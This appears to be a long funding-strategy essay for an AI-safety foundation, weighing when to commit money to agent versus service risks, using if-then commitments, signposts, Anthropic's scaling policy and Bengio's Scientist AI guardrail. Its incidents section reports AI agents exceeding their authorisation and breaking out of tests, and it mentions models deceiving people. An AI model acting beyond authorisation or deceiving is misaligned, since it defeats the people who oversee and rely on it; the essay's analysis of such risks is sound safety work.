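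The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8 percent, almost 60. The formula implies that the first sectors, where the potential damage is small, should adopt the faster technology sooner, after about nine years rather than 18, but that the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its future benefits are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them.

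These timescales are not forecasts for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions. In particular, they assume that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, trying it in a few sectors could be better than waiting. A foundation would learn more about supervising agents by paying for a trial in one hospital than by watching from outside.

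In the model, firms adopt too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others. Sector-by-sector taxes could correct this. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen is a cruder remedy that would help but not fully correct the problem. Without such policies, the foundation can't count on having the time that gradual adoption would allow. It can still borrow the idea of making easily reversed commitments first.

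### Which investments can a funder redirect?

The table ranks investments from the easiest to redirect to the hardest. The order is a judgement rather than a measurement.

| Investment | What redirecting it requires | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | A decision by the board | Only the time spent waiting |
| Computing access | Different experiments | Hours that expire before anyone uses them |
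| General engineering skill | Weeks or months of learning | Some speed at first |
| Evaluation tools | New tasks and new scoring | The old tests, but often not the method |
| Specialist teams | Perhaps a year or more of retraining | Expertise, and people who would rather leave |
| Institutions | New staff or a new mandate | Reputation and trust |
| Laws | Another round of negotiation and votes | Years of work, and firms' spending on compliance |

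A few safety investments have been successfully redirected. OpenAI adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it had used in games, for language models. METR extended its time-horizon method from programming to self-driving but still needed new tasks, so methods may last longer than the tests built with them. The EU added general-purpose models to its AI Act late in the process, which was probably easier than amending a finished law would have been.

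These cases are weak evidence of how often redirection works, because people rarely write about teams that tried to change direction and broke up. None involves moving a whole group of specialists from services to agents, the change the foundation most wants to know about.

The details of an investment can also change its place in the ranking. Cash is inflexible if a donor has restricted its use. A law can be fairly flexible if it requires a regulator to review the rules every two years. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends regulation of this kind as the default for new technologies, so that governments can update the rules as they learn. But if officials can easily improve a rule, companies may also find it easy to persuade them to weaken it, so a law is sometimes valuable because it is hard to reverse.

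### Redeployable work and robust work

A funder can move redeployable work from the problems of AI services to those of AI agents, or the reverse, whereas robust work is useful in both futures as it is. Someone who tests chat services can be redeployed to test agents, even if her current tests are useless for them. Better protection against the theft of AI models is robust, even if the people who work on it could do nothing else. Cash is the most redeployable investment, but it provides no protection until someone spends it.

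Without further information, the foundation's best plan at p = 0.4 was to spend 50 units on robust work, 32 on agents and 18 on services, for an expected value of 14.1. The foundation would fund the robust work in either case, so it has no reason to delay spending those 50 units and can hold back the rest.

If the foundation then learns which future is coming, the other 50 units are worth 9.9 on average, compared with 7.1 if it had divided them between agents and services at the start. It can still accept a loss of up to 29 percent from waiting, but the loss now applies only to the specialised half. If it held back all 100 units, it could accept a loss of only 19 percent, because the delay would also reduce the value of the robust work.

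### What flexibility costs

A foundation that renews its grants every year can change direction quickly. But a good researcher may turn down a one-year grant for a permanent job at an AI company, and one who takes the grant may spend part of the year applying for the next. Short projects also have less time to produce results, as the MATS fellows found. The foundation could promise researchers three years' salary and review their topics every year, which would keep the work flexible without making their jobs insecure. This is only a partial solution, because researchers who care about one problem may not want to switch to another.

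Generalists may also lack depth. Someone who can work on either misuse or agents is less likely to notice a subtle flaw in a method for detecting deception than someone who has studied nothing else for years. If generalists achieve 15 percent less than specialists and waiting loses another 15 percent of the value, staying flexible is worth 14 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 10.1, with perfect information, which is hardly better than committing now. With the signal that is right 80 percent of the time, it is worth 8.4, which is clearly worse.

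Holding back money has drawbacks that returns on the money may not make up for. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late. New organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and the first groups to arrive can set the agenda. More money in 2028 or 2029 may come too late to be useful.

This argument is strong for institutions and weaker for experiments that AI will soon make much cheaper. It also complicates the ranking, because the investments that are hardest to redirect are often the slowest to build. A foundation that keeps all its money in cash until it knows whether to expect AI services or AI agents may be unable to buy an experienced institution at any price. It could instead found a small institution now with a broad mandate, such as testing AI systems of every kind, and decide later where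 to expand it.

### Should unspent money be invested in AI companies?

A foundation that holds back money can invest it in the companies whose activities it opposes, a strategy that Roth Tran (2019) introduced as "mission hedging" in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* For example, a climate foundation might buy shares in oil companies. If oil does well, the climate suffers, but the foundation has more money to respond. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that this is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university with broad aims would have little reason to use it.

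Shares in AI companies could play the same role for AI safety, but a 2022 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum found that they would usually be worse than an ordinary portfolio. It assumed that AI shares return no more than the market on average, that donors can borrow at 2 percent, and that a dollar becomes more valuable in proportion to AI progress. It compared the two investments at the same volatility, 30 percent a year. A diversified portfolio is less volatile, so an investor can borrow more to enlarge it before reaching that level. With borrowing, a portfolio of global shares and bonds had an expected return of 12 percent a year, while the analysis's figures imply about 8 percent for AI shares.

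AI shares would have to make up the gap by rising sharply when AI advances quickly, but the link between AI progress and share prices is probably too weak for that. Across American industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was about 0.2, and the analysis took 0.5 as an upper limit for a carefully chosen AI portfolio. In another version of the model, where money simply grows until AGI arrives, AI shares were not the better choice under any plausible assumptions.

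The conclusion is less secure for a foundation that can't borrow, since the ordinary portfolio's advantage comes largely from borrowing. The analysis suggests that such investors probably should hedge. Its market data ended in 2021 at the latest, when AI was a small part of large technology companies' business, so the correlation could well be higher now. The analysis gives a 70 percent chance that AI safety donors should avoid adding to such a hedge, and by its own account has little justification for the assumed value of money.

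Suppose that, in the invented example, an ordinary portfolio grows from 100 units to 112 by the time the foundation learns the truth. At p = 0.4, that portfolio is worth 14.8. An AI portfolio that reached 140 units if agents arrive and 90 if services last would be worth 15.2, even though it would hold less money on average. If it instead reached 120 units with agents and 100 with services, it would be worth slightly less than the ordinary portfolio.

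Some donors already have too much of this hedge. *Most donors get risk wrong* warns that people who hold AI shares often have their wealth in a single company, and notes that semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion of value in one month. A single company can fail while AI as a whole advances, and the donor then loses money just as the need for it grows. The donor may also be unable to sell shares in a private company in time.

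### When waiting is worth nothing

Option value disappears if the foundation will learn nothing useful before it has to act. In the table of signals, evidence that is right only half the time leaves the expected value at 10, so there is no gain to offset any loss from waiting. The foundation could end up learning nothing useful if the companies with the best agents published nothing about how they use them, or if it never agreed on what evidence would change its mind.

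Good evidence is useless if it comes too late. Suppose a foundation will need a method for supervising agents in 30 months, and developing one takes 24. It has to start within six months, so only evidence that arrives before then can affect its decision. If it recruits and trains people now, so that the remaining work takes 15 months, it can gather evidence for 15 months before deciding.

If the foundation can wait for the 80 percent signal without any other loss, it could spend up to 25 of its 100 units on keeping teams ready and still do as well as if it had committed everything at once. It can spend this much because returns diminish, so the last 25 units would have achieved relatively little. If the signal never comes, though, the remaining 75 units are worth only 8.7, and the foundation would have done better to spend all 100 at the start.

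## Which signals should move money and people?

A foundation that holds money back or keeps a team ready has to decide what would make it act. It could use its judgement when the evidence comes in, or it could set a trigger in advance, which is the level of an indicator at which it will move money or people.

### Why fix triggers in advance?

One reason is that the shift to agents will probably come in small steps, and people get used to each one. A board that would have been alarmed in 2024 by agents working alone for an hour may not react in 2027 to agents working alone for a day, because last quarter's figure was nearly as high. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary rule from 2020, under which developers would pause if AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. According to the essay, AI models have since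 done such things or come close. The example is a little too convenient because its conditions were chosen in hindsight, and a rule actually written in 2020 would be much harder to dismiss.

The other reason to set the level in advance is motivated reasoning. Staff who run a programme on misuse have colleagues and grantees who would lose money if the foundation moved funding to agents, so they will easily find flaws in the evidence for agents. Staff who want to hire agent researchers have the opposite bias. The two groups can agree on a level more easily before anyone knows whom it will favour.

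But people know less when they set a trigger than they will when the time comes to use it. Suppose the foundation had decided in early 2025 to act once METR measured a time horizon of 100 hours. METR's tests turned out to be unreliable above 16 hours, so the foundation could have waited indefinitely, however capable agents became.

### How flood planners use signals

Dutch water managers face a similar problem, since they must build defences years before they know how far the sea will rise. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) describe a plan as a sequence of actions, each of which works until conditions change too much. They draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations where planners can switch actions. They estimated, for example, that the existing plan for supplying fresh water from the IJsselmeer, a large lake, would be enough for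 about 30 years, and that improvements could add another ten. Planners track indicators, called signposts, and start a prepared action when one reaches its trigger. Some triggers lead to a small correction, and others to a reassessment of the whole plan.

Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, found that signposts near the cause of a change often move earlier and more clearly, while those near its effects are more convincing. Flood damage would persuade politicians, but severe floods are too rare to show a trend in time. Planners can instead watch something common that tends to change along with severe floods, such as a river's average flow. The choice of signpost can delay detection by about a decade. In simulations of a climate 4°C warmer by 2100, a trend in the shortage of rainfall typically became detectable between about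 2025 and 2035, but a trend in average summer river flow took until 2035 to 2045.

Signals about AI involve the same trade-off between strong evidence and early warning. Deaths caused by unsupervised agents would convince a foundation's board, but they would come too late to be useful. The number of hospitals that let agents act without approval should rise earlier. Haasnoot and colleagues would accept weak evidence as a reason for cheap steps, such as further research, but would usually ask for strong evidence before large investments.

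There is little proof that this kind of planning works better than ordinary judgement. The 2013 paper tested it on a simplified version of the Rhine delta and acknowledges that nobody can prove a planning method's worth without a competing plan to compare it with. By 2018 the Dutch programme was still looking for trends and had set no numerical triggers. Its early warning about faster sea-level rise had led to more research but no change in the plan.

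### If-then commitments and their record

AI companies have tried something stricter, called if-then commitments. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He calls the capability a tripwire, and his main example is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. To be more exact, he suggests imagining someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, who would have a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help.

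People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, which would help a divided board. But the danger is hard to measure because nobody can run the real experiment. Testers instead use easier tasks, such as written questions about biology. If a model fails them, it is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show that it is close.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The policies also influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the policy, the company's models would be easier to trick into giving such help (*Responsible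 Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He works at Anthropic and led the policy's later revision, so he is well informed but not neutral.

The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic (2026) found them far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

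In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. It now separates what it will do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports. Its stated reasons included ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and protections that no company could achieve alone.

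Williams and Freund also point out that declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have required very expensive protections or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Setting the threshold in advance therefore had not removed motivated reasoning, because the company still had to decide whether a model had reached it. Karnofsky adds that a badly chosen commitment can make it harder to do the right thing. He worries that the policy's emphasis on a few prominent security measures led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary ones.

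The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the change a broken promise. The old policy had an escape clause for when competitors took fewer precautions. But one reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to commitments that nobody would follow. They still fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

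The new arrangement has a short and mixed record. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, so outsiders have had little time to hold the company to any one version. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal, an automated search for weaknesses in its filters, almost three months early, though Anthropic graded this result itself.

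In late November Anthropic slowed down, though no promise required it to. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. This is some evidence for relying on judgement rather than fixed triggers, though nothing obliges the company to do the same again.

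This is easier for the foundation than for Anthropic, because no competitor gains when the foundation moves a few units between programmes. The foundation can also keep its response small enough that nobody is tempted to deny the evidence, and ask someone with no stake in either programme to read the figures. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than risks that build up gradually. Since the shift to agents will probably be gradual, the foundation should move its budget in steps.

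### Which indicators are worth watching?

*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* proposes judging signposts by their relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Parsimony matters because a board that follows thirty indicators can easily find one that supports what it already wanted to do. The table rates six candidate signposts. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence about task lengths and adoption.

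| Indicator | How early it moves | Reliability | Who controls the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Earliest | Fairly good for growth in programming, poor elsewhere | METR, with access from AI companies | Agents can improve while nobody delegates more to them |
| Delegated task length | Early | Moderate, since AI often makes the estimates | AI companies | A person may guide the AI through a long job in small steps |
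| Unsupervised use | Midway | Moderate within one product, poor across products | AI companies and survey firms | New users, faster models or changed settings can move the figure |
| Permissions granted | Midway, often before heavy use | Good from system settings, weaker from surveys | Organisations that use agents | Some permissions go unused, and outside rules can restrict them |
| Incidents | Irregular | Poor as a count | Mostly the companies involved | More testing or disclosure raises the count |
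| Insurance and liability terms | Late | Fairly good, but changes are rare | Insurers, courts and AI companies | Insurers may refuse cover through ignorance, or underprice it to win customers |

The time horizon is the best of these signals for deciding when to prepare. Permissions are probably the best for deciding when to move larger sums, because they are closest to the delegation test and an organisation normally has to grant them before an agent can act alone. But permissions can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, Anthropic's revised usage policy, which took effect in November, requires high-risk health, legal and financial uses to involve a person with the authority to change Claude's recommendations. A hospital might therefore withdraw a permission even while its confidence in agents was growing.

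Insurance deserves attention even though it is a late signal. An insurer that covers agents' unsupervised mistakes at an ordinary price is risking its own money, so its decision is better evidence that agents are trustworthy than the survey answer of a manager who risks nothing by saying so.

### What do incidents show?

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had acted beyond their authorisation during tests or training. These incidents show that the limits people set for agents can be badly built. They are also good evidence that agents will be dangerous if companies give them broad permissions without better controls.

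They say much less about how far the economy has shifted, because they happened inside the companies that build AI. An agent can break out of a test while almost every hospital and law firm still approves each step. The number of incidents also depends on how many tests companies run and how much they disclose. If a company reports four incidents in a million runs one year and eight in four million the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved. (These figures are invented.)

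The foundation should therefore use incidents mainly to judge how valuable its agent work is. The 64/36 split was based on this work being worth twice as much as services work. If the board raises that factor to 2.5 because of incidents, the best split becomes 74/26. But incidents may also lead regulators to restrict agents. If that lowers the chance of agents from 40 to 35 percent, the best split returns to 64/36.

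The cause of an incident also affects which work to fund. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that its incidents were best explained by misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Misconfigured tests are a reason to fund better security, which is robust work, while goals that developers never intended are a reason to fund research on how training produces them.

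### Combining signals

In the earlier example, a signal that was right 80 percent of the time raised the chance of agents from 40 to 73 percent. Suppose the foundation's survey is such a signal, and it shows a sharp rise in permissions. The rise is four times as likely if agents are coming as if services will last, so it favours agents by 4 to 1. Odds make it easier to add a second signal:

New odds = old odds × strength of the signal

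The odds of a future of agents start at 2 to 3, and the survey raises them to 8 to 3. If an AI company's usage records independently favour agents by 4 to 1, the odds rise to 32 to 3, or 91 percent. But if the records turn out to be a consultant's summary of the same survey, they add no new evidence and the probability stays at 73 percent.

Most pairs of indicators fall between full copying and full independence. Suppose the usage records repeat the survey half the time and are independent otherwise. If agents are coming, the chance that both point to agents is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.72. If services are going to last, it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.12. Together they favour agents by 6 to 1, rather than the 16 to 1 of two independent indicators, which puts the probability of agents at 80 percent. Copying half the time therefore removes more than half of what independent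 usage records would have added.

Haasnoot and colleagues recommend using several signposts and correcting for the correlation between them, to avoid overconfidence. The foundation will rarely know the correlation, but it can ask what single event would change two signposts together. For example, a better model could lengthen both time horizons and run times in the same week. A survey of hospitals and an insurer's prices have fewer causes in common, though a well-publicised accident would affect both.

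The strength of each signal is also a guess. If the survey and the usage records each favour agents by only 2 to 1, together they give a 73 percent probability for agents, no more than one signal was supposed to give alone. This uncertainty is a good reason to move less money than the formula would, which at 73 percent is 97 of the 100 units into agent work.

### A sample rule

The foundation could adopt the following rule. All the levels are illustrative.

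| Part of the rule | What the foundation does |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Spends 64 units on agents and 36 on services |
| Survey indicator | Checks whether at least 25 percent of organisations let agents take important actions without approval |
| Usage indicator | Checks AI companies' records for whether at least 25 percent of delegated work consists of day-long tasks without step-by-step approval |
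| One indicator passes | Checks the figure and looks for people to hire, but moves no money |
| Both pass for two quarters running | Moves 12 units from services to agents |
| Both still pass six months later | Moves another 12 units |
| Both fall below 15 percent for two quarters | Cancels any further move and returns the money as grants end |
| Review date | Reconsiders the whole rule after 12 months, or sooner if a source stops publishing |

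No AI company currently publishes the usage figure in this form, so the foundation would have to negotiate for it or choose a substitute. The gap between 25 and 15 percent keeps the foundation from moving money back and forth when a figure stays close to the trigger. Researchers could not plan their work if their funding changed every quarter.

*Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* recommends testing whether a plan can adapt in time before anyone adopts it. To test the response to a false alarm, suppose a popular product starts approving agents' actions by default. Both indicators pass 25 percent and the foundation moves 12 units, but companies then switch the setting off because of errors. AI services remain the norm, and the value of the foundation's services work has fallen from 6 to 4.9. If the foundation had moved straight to 97/3, the value would have fallen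 to 1.7.

Real surveys can produce similar alarms. The figure in VentureBeat's surveys about letting agents change live software was 75 percent in July 2026 and 56 percent a month later. A rule that acted on a single reading of 60 percent or more would have been triggered in July and looked mistaken in August.

Suppose the foundation misses a shift in which agents take over most AI work inside AI companies and a few large banks. The survey results barely change because the survey counts organisations rather than agents, so the foundation never moves any money. Its agent work is then worth 16, compared with 18.8 if it had made both moves. The loss is modest because the foundation had already put 64 units into agents. If it had started at 20/80 and relied on the rule for warning, its agent work would be worth only 8.9. The board could still spot the shift during the review.

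The board could also make the rule more sensitive by acting when either indicator passes. Suppose the indicators are independent and each is right 80 percent of the time. Requiring both gives a false alarm in 4 percent of cases where services last, but misses 36 percent of shifts. Requiring only one raises false alarms to 36 percent and cuts missed shifts to 4 percent. With a single move of 12 units and a 40 percent chance of agents, both versions raise the expected value from 10 to about 10.3. The board can therefore choose between them on other grounds, such as how hard it would be to rebuild a services team after a false alarm.

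## Can the safety community change which world arrives?

Under its rule, the foundation only watches for agents and prepares for them. But laws, products and the decisions of AI companies will partly determine how much work agents take over, and people in AI safety may be able to influence all of these. If they can, the 40 percent chance of agents depends partly on what they do, and the foundation could spend money on changing which world arrives as well as on preparing for each.

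If a campaign lowered the chance of agents from 40 percent to a third, the foundation should also shift some of its remaining money toward preparing for a services world. The best share for agents would fall from 64 percent to 50 percent, because misuse and the other dangers of a services world would be more likely.

### Building capable AI that is not an agent

One way to prevent a future of AI agents is to build an alternative that people want just as much. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, thinks people can have the benefits of AI without agents, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world rather than act on it. One part would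 generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer.

In this account, agency depends on intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no way to act. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, summarises the plan in *Research* as pursuing intelligence while limiting goals and affordances.

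*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might achieve this. First, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. An article that calls a drug harmless becomes a record that a certain author made that claim on a certain date. If a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, the system should treat the plea as something to explain rather than a wish to adopt.

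The developers then train a predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Otherwise, the system could learn to bring about the events it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will collapse may cause customers to withdraw their money, which makes a collapse more likely.

The same predictor can serve as a guardrail for another AI system. It compares the probability of harm if the system acts (h₁) with the probability if it does nothing (h₀):

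Excess risk = ln(h₁/(1 − h₁)) − ln(h₀/(1 − h₀))

The guardrail blocks the action if the result is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the chance of harm is 0.1 percent if the system does nothing. An action that raises the chance to 0.2 percent scores 0.7 and goes ahead. One that raises it to 1 percent scores 2.3, so the guardrail blocks it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training favours that pattern. For example, if a disaster required 20 independent underestimates, each with a 50 percent chance of happening by accident, all 20 would happen together about once in a million times. A single flaw behind all 20 answers would make the disaster far more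 likely, so much depends on whether the assumptions hold for a real system. The paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished algorithm, and its proof doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

### LawZero's money and results

LawZero started with US$30 million and had more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, though LawZero (2026) describes the amount as "up to" that sum. The money will pay for researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin.

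The published results are still mostly theory and experiments on other developers' models. In one experiment, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal signals of existing language models and found that the models could often tell which sentence had been affected. The finding is useful, but it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would work. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. A trained system that outsiders could compare with commercial models would be much better evidence that customers might choose it over an agent.

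LawZero may also do more for an agentic world than for a services world, at least at first. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail for existing models, and that it might build a completely new model later. Germany's digital minister called the project an alternative to autonomous agents, while Canada's AI minister said it would provide oversight for them. A foundation that funds LawZero to prevent an agentic world might therefore end up funding safer agents instead.

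### Arguments, rules and pressure from inside

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the advocacy organisation Future of Life Institute, have argued publicly for tool AI. Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and is more willing to accept those that lack at least one of the three. His position allows a very capable medical model or a self-driving car, but not an AI that could replace a company's whole staff.

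Public argument has a poor record of stopping AI companies by itself. Patriquin notes that Bengio was the lead signatory of a 2023 open letter asking them to halt work on their most powerful models for six months, and they carried on. Public argument could still make it easier for lawmakers to pass rules that companies have to follow.

Those rules could limit the permissions agents receive, for example by requiring a person to approve every prescription. Liability works less directly, by changing what it costs to remove that person. Suppose a firm pays $2 to have someone check each of an agent's actions. Without the check, one action in 100,000 causes $500,000 of damage, an average of $5 per action. If courts make the firm pay only a quarter of the damage, it saves money by removing the check, because it then pays an average of $1.25 per action instead of $2. If the firm has to pay for all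 the damage, it keeps the check.

If better agents cause such damage only once in 500,000 actions, the average falls to $1 and the firm removes the check even under full liability. Liability would therefore delay the shift until agents were safer, but would not keep AI service-like forever. (The example assumes that the check prevents the damage and that victims can prove who caused it.)

People who work at AI companies can also refuse to build certain systems or press their employers to change course. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio urges them to reconsider their work and says that even the companies' safety researchers contribute to the race "in some ways". The interview took place after Anthropic's public listing made many of its employees millionaires. They can now afford to resign, but those who keep their shares gain if the company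 grows faster.

### Slowing AI and keeping it service-like

Pressure from inside AI companies became much more visible in 2026. Employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in September calling for slower development. Companies paused some of their work, partly because agents had exceeded their authorisation in tests. But these pauses were temporary (Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks), and the US government refused to slow development.

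The pauses are some evidence that people inside AI companies can affect the pace of development, but much weaker evidence that anyone can keep AI service-like. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 percent in six weeks. A six-week delay postpones roughly that much progress at one company, and the model the company eventually releases may be just as much of an agent.

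The shift could continue even during a pause in training, because customers can give more freedom to the agents they already have. Anthropic's research suggests that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Bengio told CBS News that the most urgent need is to stop using computing power to train new models, and that he would rather see people use most of that power to run existing ones. If companies used that computing power to run more of today's agents, delegation would increase while AI's abilities stopped growing.

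Conversely, if Scientist AI worked, AI could become much better at science while people continued to make the decisions. The table compares the main measures, and its entries are judgements.

| Measure | Does it slow AI's progress? | Does it keep AI service-like? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Yes, while it lasts | Not by itself |
| Required approval of high-risk actions | Hardly | Yes, in the sectors it covers |
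| Full liability for unsupervised actions | Perhaps slightly | Yes, until agents cause little damage |
| Capable non-agentic systems | No, and they may speed it up | Only if customers choose them and don't turn them into agents |

When an applicant promises to "slow things down", a foundation should therefore ask which of these two changes the project would bring about. More time helps people prepare for agents, but it has little effect on the chance of an agentic world unless someone uses the time to change products or laws.

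### Why influence may fail

The main obstacle is the competition that Gwern expected to draw firms from tools to agents. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. A national law may move the work abroad rather than stop it.

Users also want agents. In Anthropic's data, people delegated more when they used Claude Code than when they did the same tasks in chat, so a company that offered only chat would withhold something many customers use. Rules that bind a few large companies may not cover everyone, because some developers publish models that anyone can download. Even secret models can leak, as Bengio pointed out to CBS News, and other people can copy the methods behind them.

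A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could give Scientist AI a goal, ask which of ten actions is most likely to achieve it, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could run this loop without a person. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that bad actors might do this deliberately, and they want technical guardrails, security and law to prevent it. The 2026 paper also states that people may use the predictor as part of an agentic system. Its safety guarantee covers goals that arise inside the predictor but not goals that someone adds from outside.

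*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that non-agentic AI could make matters worse. Without it, early agents might plan poorly and have little influence, which would give people time to learn from the agents' mistakes. If excellent forecasting systems already exist when someone builds an agent with dangerous goals, the agent can consult them and plan competently at once. This danger depends on who can use the forecasting systems. A system that answers any question over the internet would help a dangerous agent far more than one that a few laboratories use under supervision.

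### Narrow restrictions and delay

Competition does not always prevent people from restricting a technology. Human cloning, for example, has remained largely off limits despite scientists' interest in it. This is only mildly encouraging, because almost any business might profit from agents, while few would have profited from cloning people. Bengio and colleagues hope a safe alternative to agents would make coordination easier, since countries that could get most of AI's benefits without agents would give up less by restricting them.

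Restrictions may also work better if they cover only a few dangerous uses. A hospital needs a licence and keeps records, so a regulator can check whether a doctor approved each prescription, no matter who made the model, without having to control every copy of the software.

In the earlier example of 100 hours of AI work, only 25 were outside programming and administration. Even if rules kept people in charge of all 25, agents could take over the other 75, and the shift to an agentic world would still happen. Narrow rules may therefore barely change the probability of an agentic world while making that world less dangerous.

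Making an agentic world less bad can be worth as much as working to prevent it. Suppose an agentic world is 50 units worse than a services world, and narrow rules reduce the gap to 40. If the chance of an agentic world is 40 percent, the rules gain an average of 0.4 × 10, or 4 units. A campaign that left the gap at 50 would have to lower the chance of an agentic world by 8 percentage points to gain as much.

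Delaying the shift is also valuable, even if it still happens eventually. With a 20 percent chance of a shift each year, a two-year safety project has a 64 percent chance of finishing before it happens. If restrictions cut the yearly chance to 10 percent, the project's chance rises to 81 percent. The shift would still have an 88 percent chance of happening within 20 years, so almost all the benefit comes from using the extra time to prepare.

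### What must influence achieve to be worth funding?

The foundation can compare influence with its other work by asking what one more unit of money would do. Keep the gap between the two worlds at 50 units, on the same scale that values the foundation's whole 64/36 split at 10, and let this gap already include what the safety work achieves in each world. One more unit of agent work adds 0.4/√64 to the expected value, and one more unit of services work adds 0.6/(2√36). Both equal 0.05. If a unit spent on influence lowers the probability of agents by d, it gains 50d, so it matches the other work when:

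50 × d = 0.05

d = 0.001

A unit of influence must therefore lower the probability by at least 0.1 percentage points, for example from 40 to 39.9 percent. The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap.

| How much worse the agentic world is | Reduction needed from each unit |
|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 percentage point |
| 10 units | 0.5 points |
| 50 units | 0.1 points |
| 500 units | 0.01 points |

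If the 50 units did not already include the benefits of safety work, the board would have to adjust them. The 64/36 split is worth 16 units if agents arrive and 6 if services last, so the gap would fall to 40 units and the required reduction would rise to 0.125 points.

A larger campaign has to achieve slightly more per unit, because the first units taken from the hedge are the least valuable. Taking 10 units lowers the hedge's value from 10 to about 9.5, so the campaign must lower the probability by about 1 percentage point. A campaign with a 5 percent chance of lowering the probability by 20 points would achieve this on average. A campaign for a major law might fit this description, since it would have a large effect if the law passed and almost none if it didn't.

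The board also has to agree that an agentic world would be worse. It could be better, since Sytsma estimated that going without agents until 2045 could cost more than a year's GDP. If the board sees a 70 percent chance that agents make the world worse by 50 units and a 30 percent chance that they make it better by 50, then on average they make it worse by only 20. Each unit of effort must then lower the probability of an agentic world by 0.25 percentage points.

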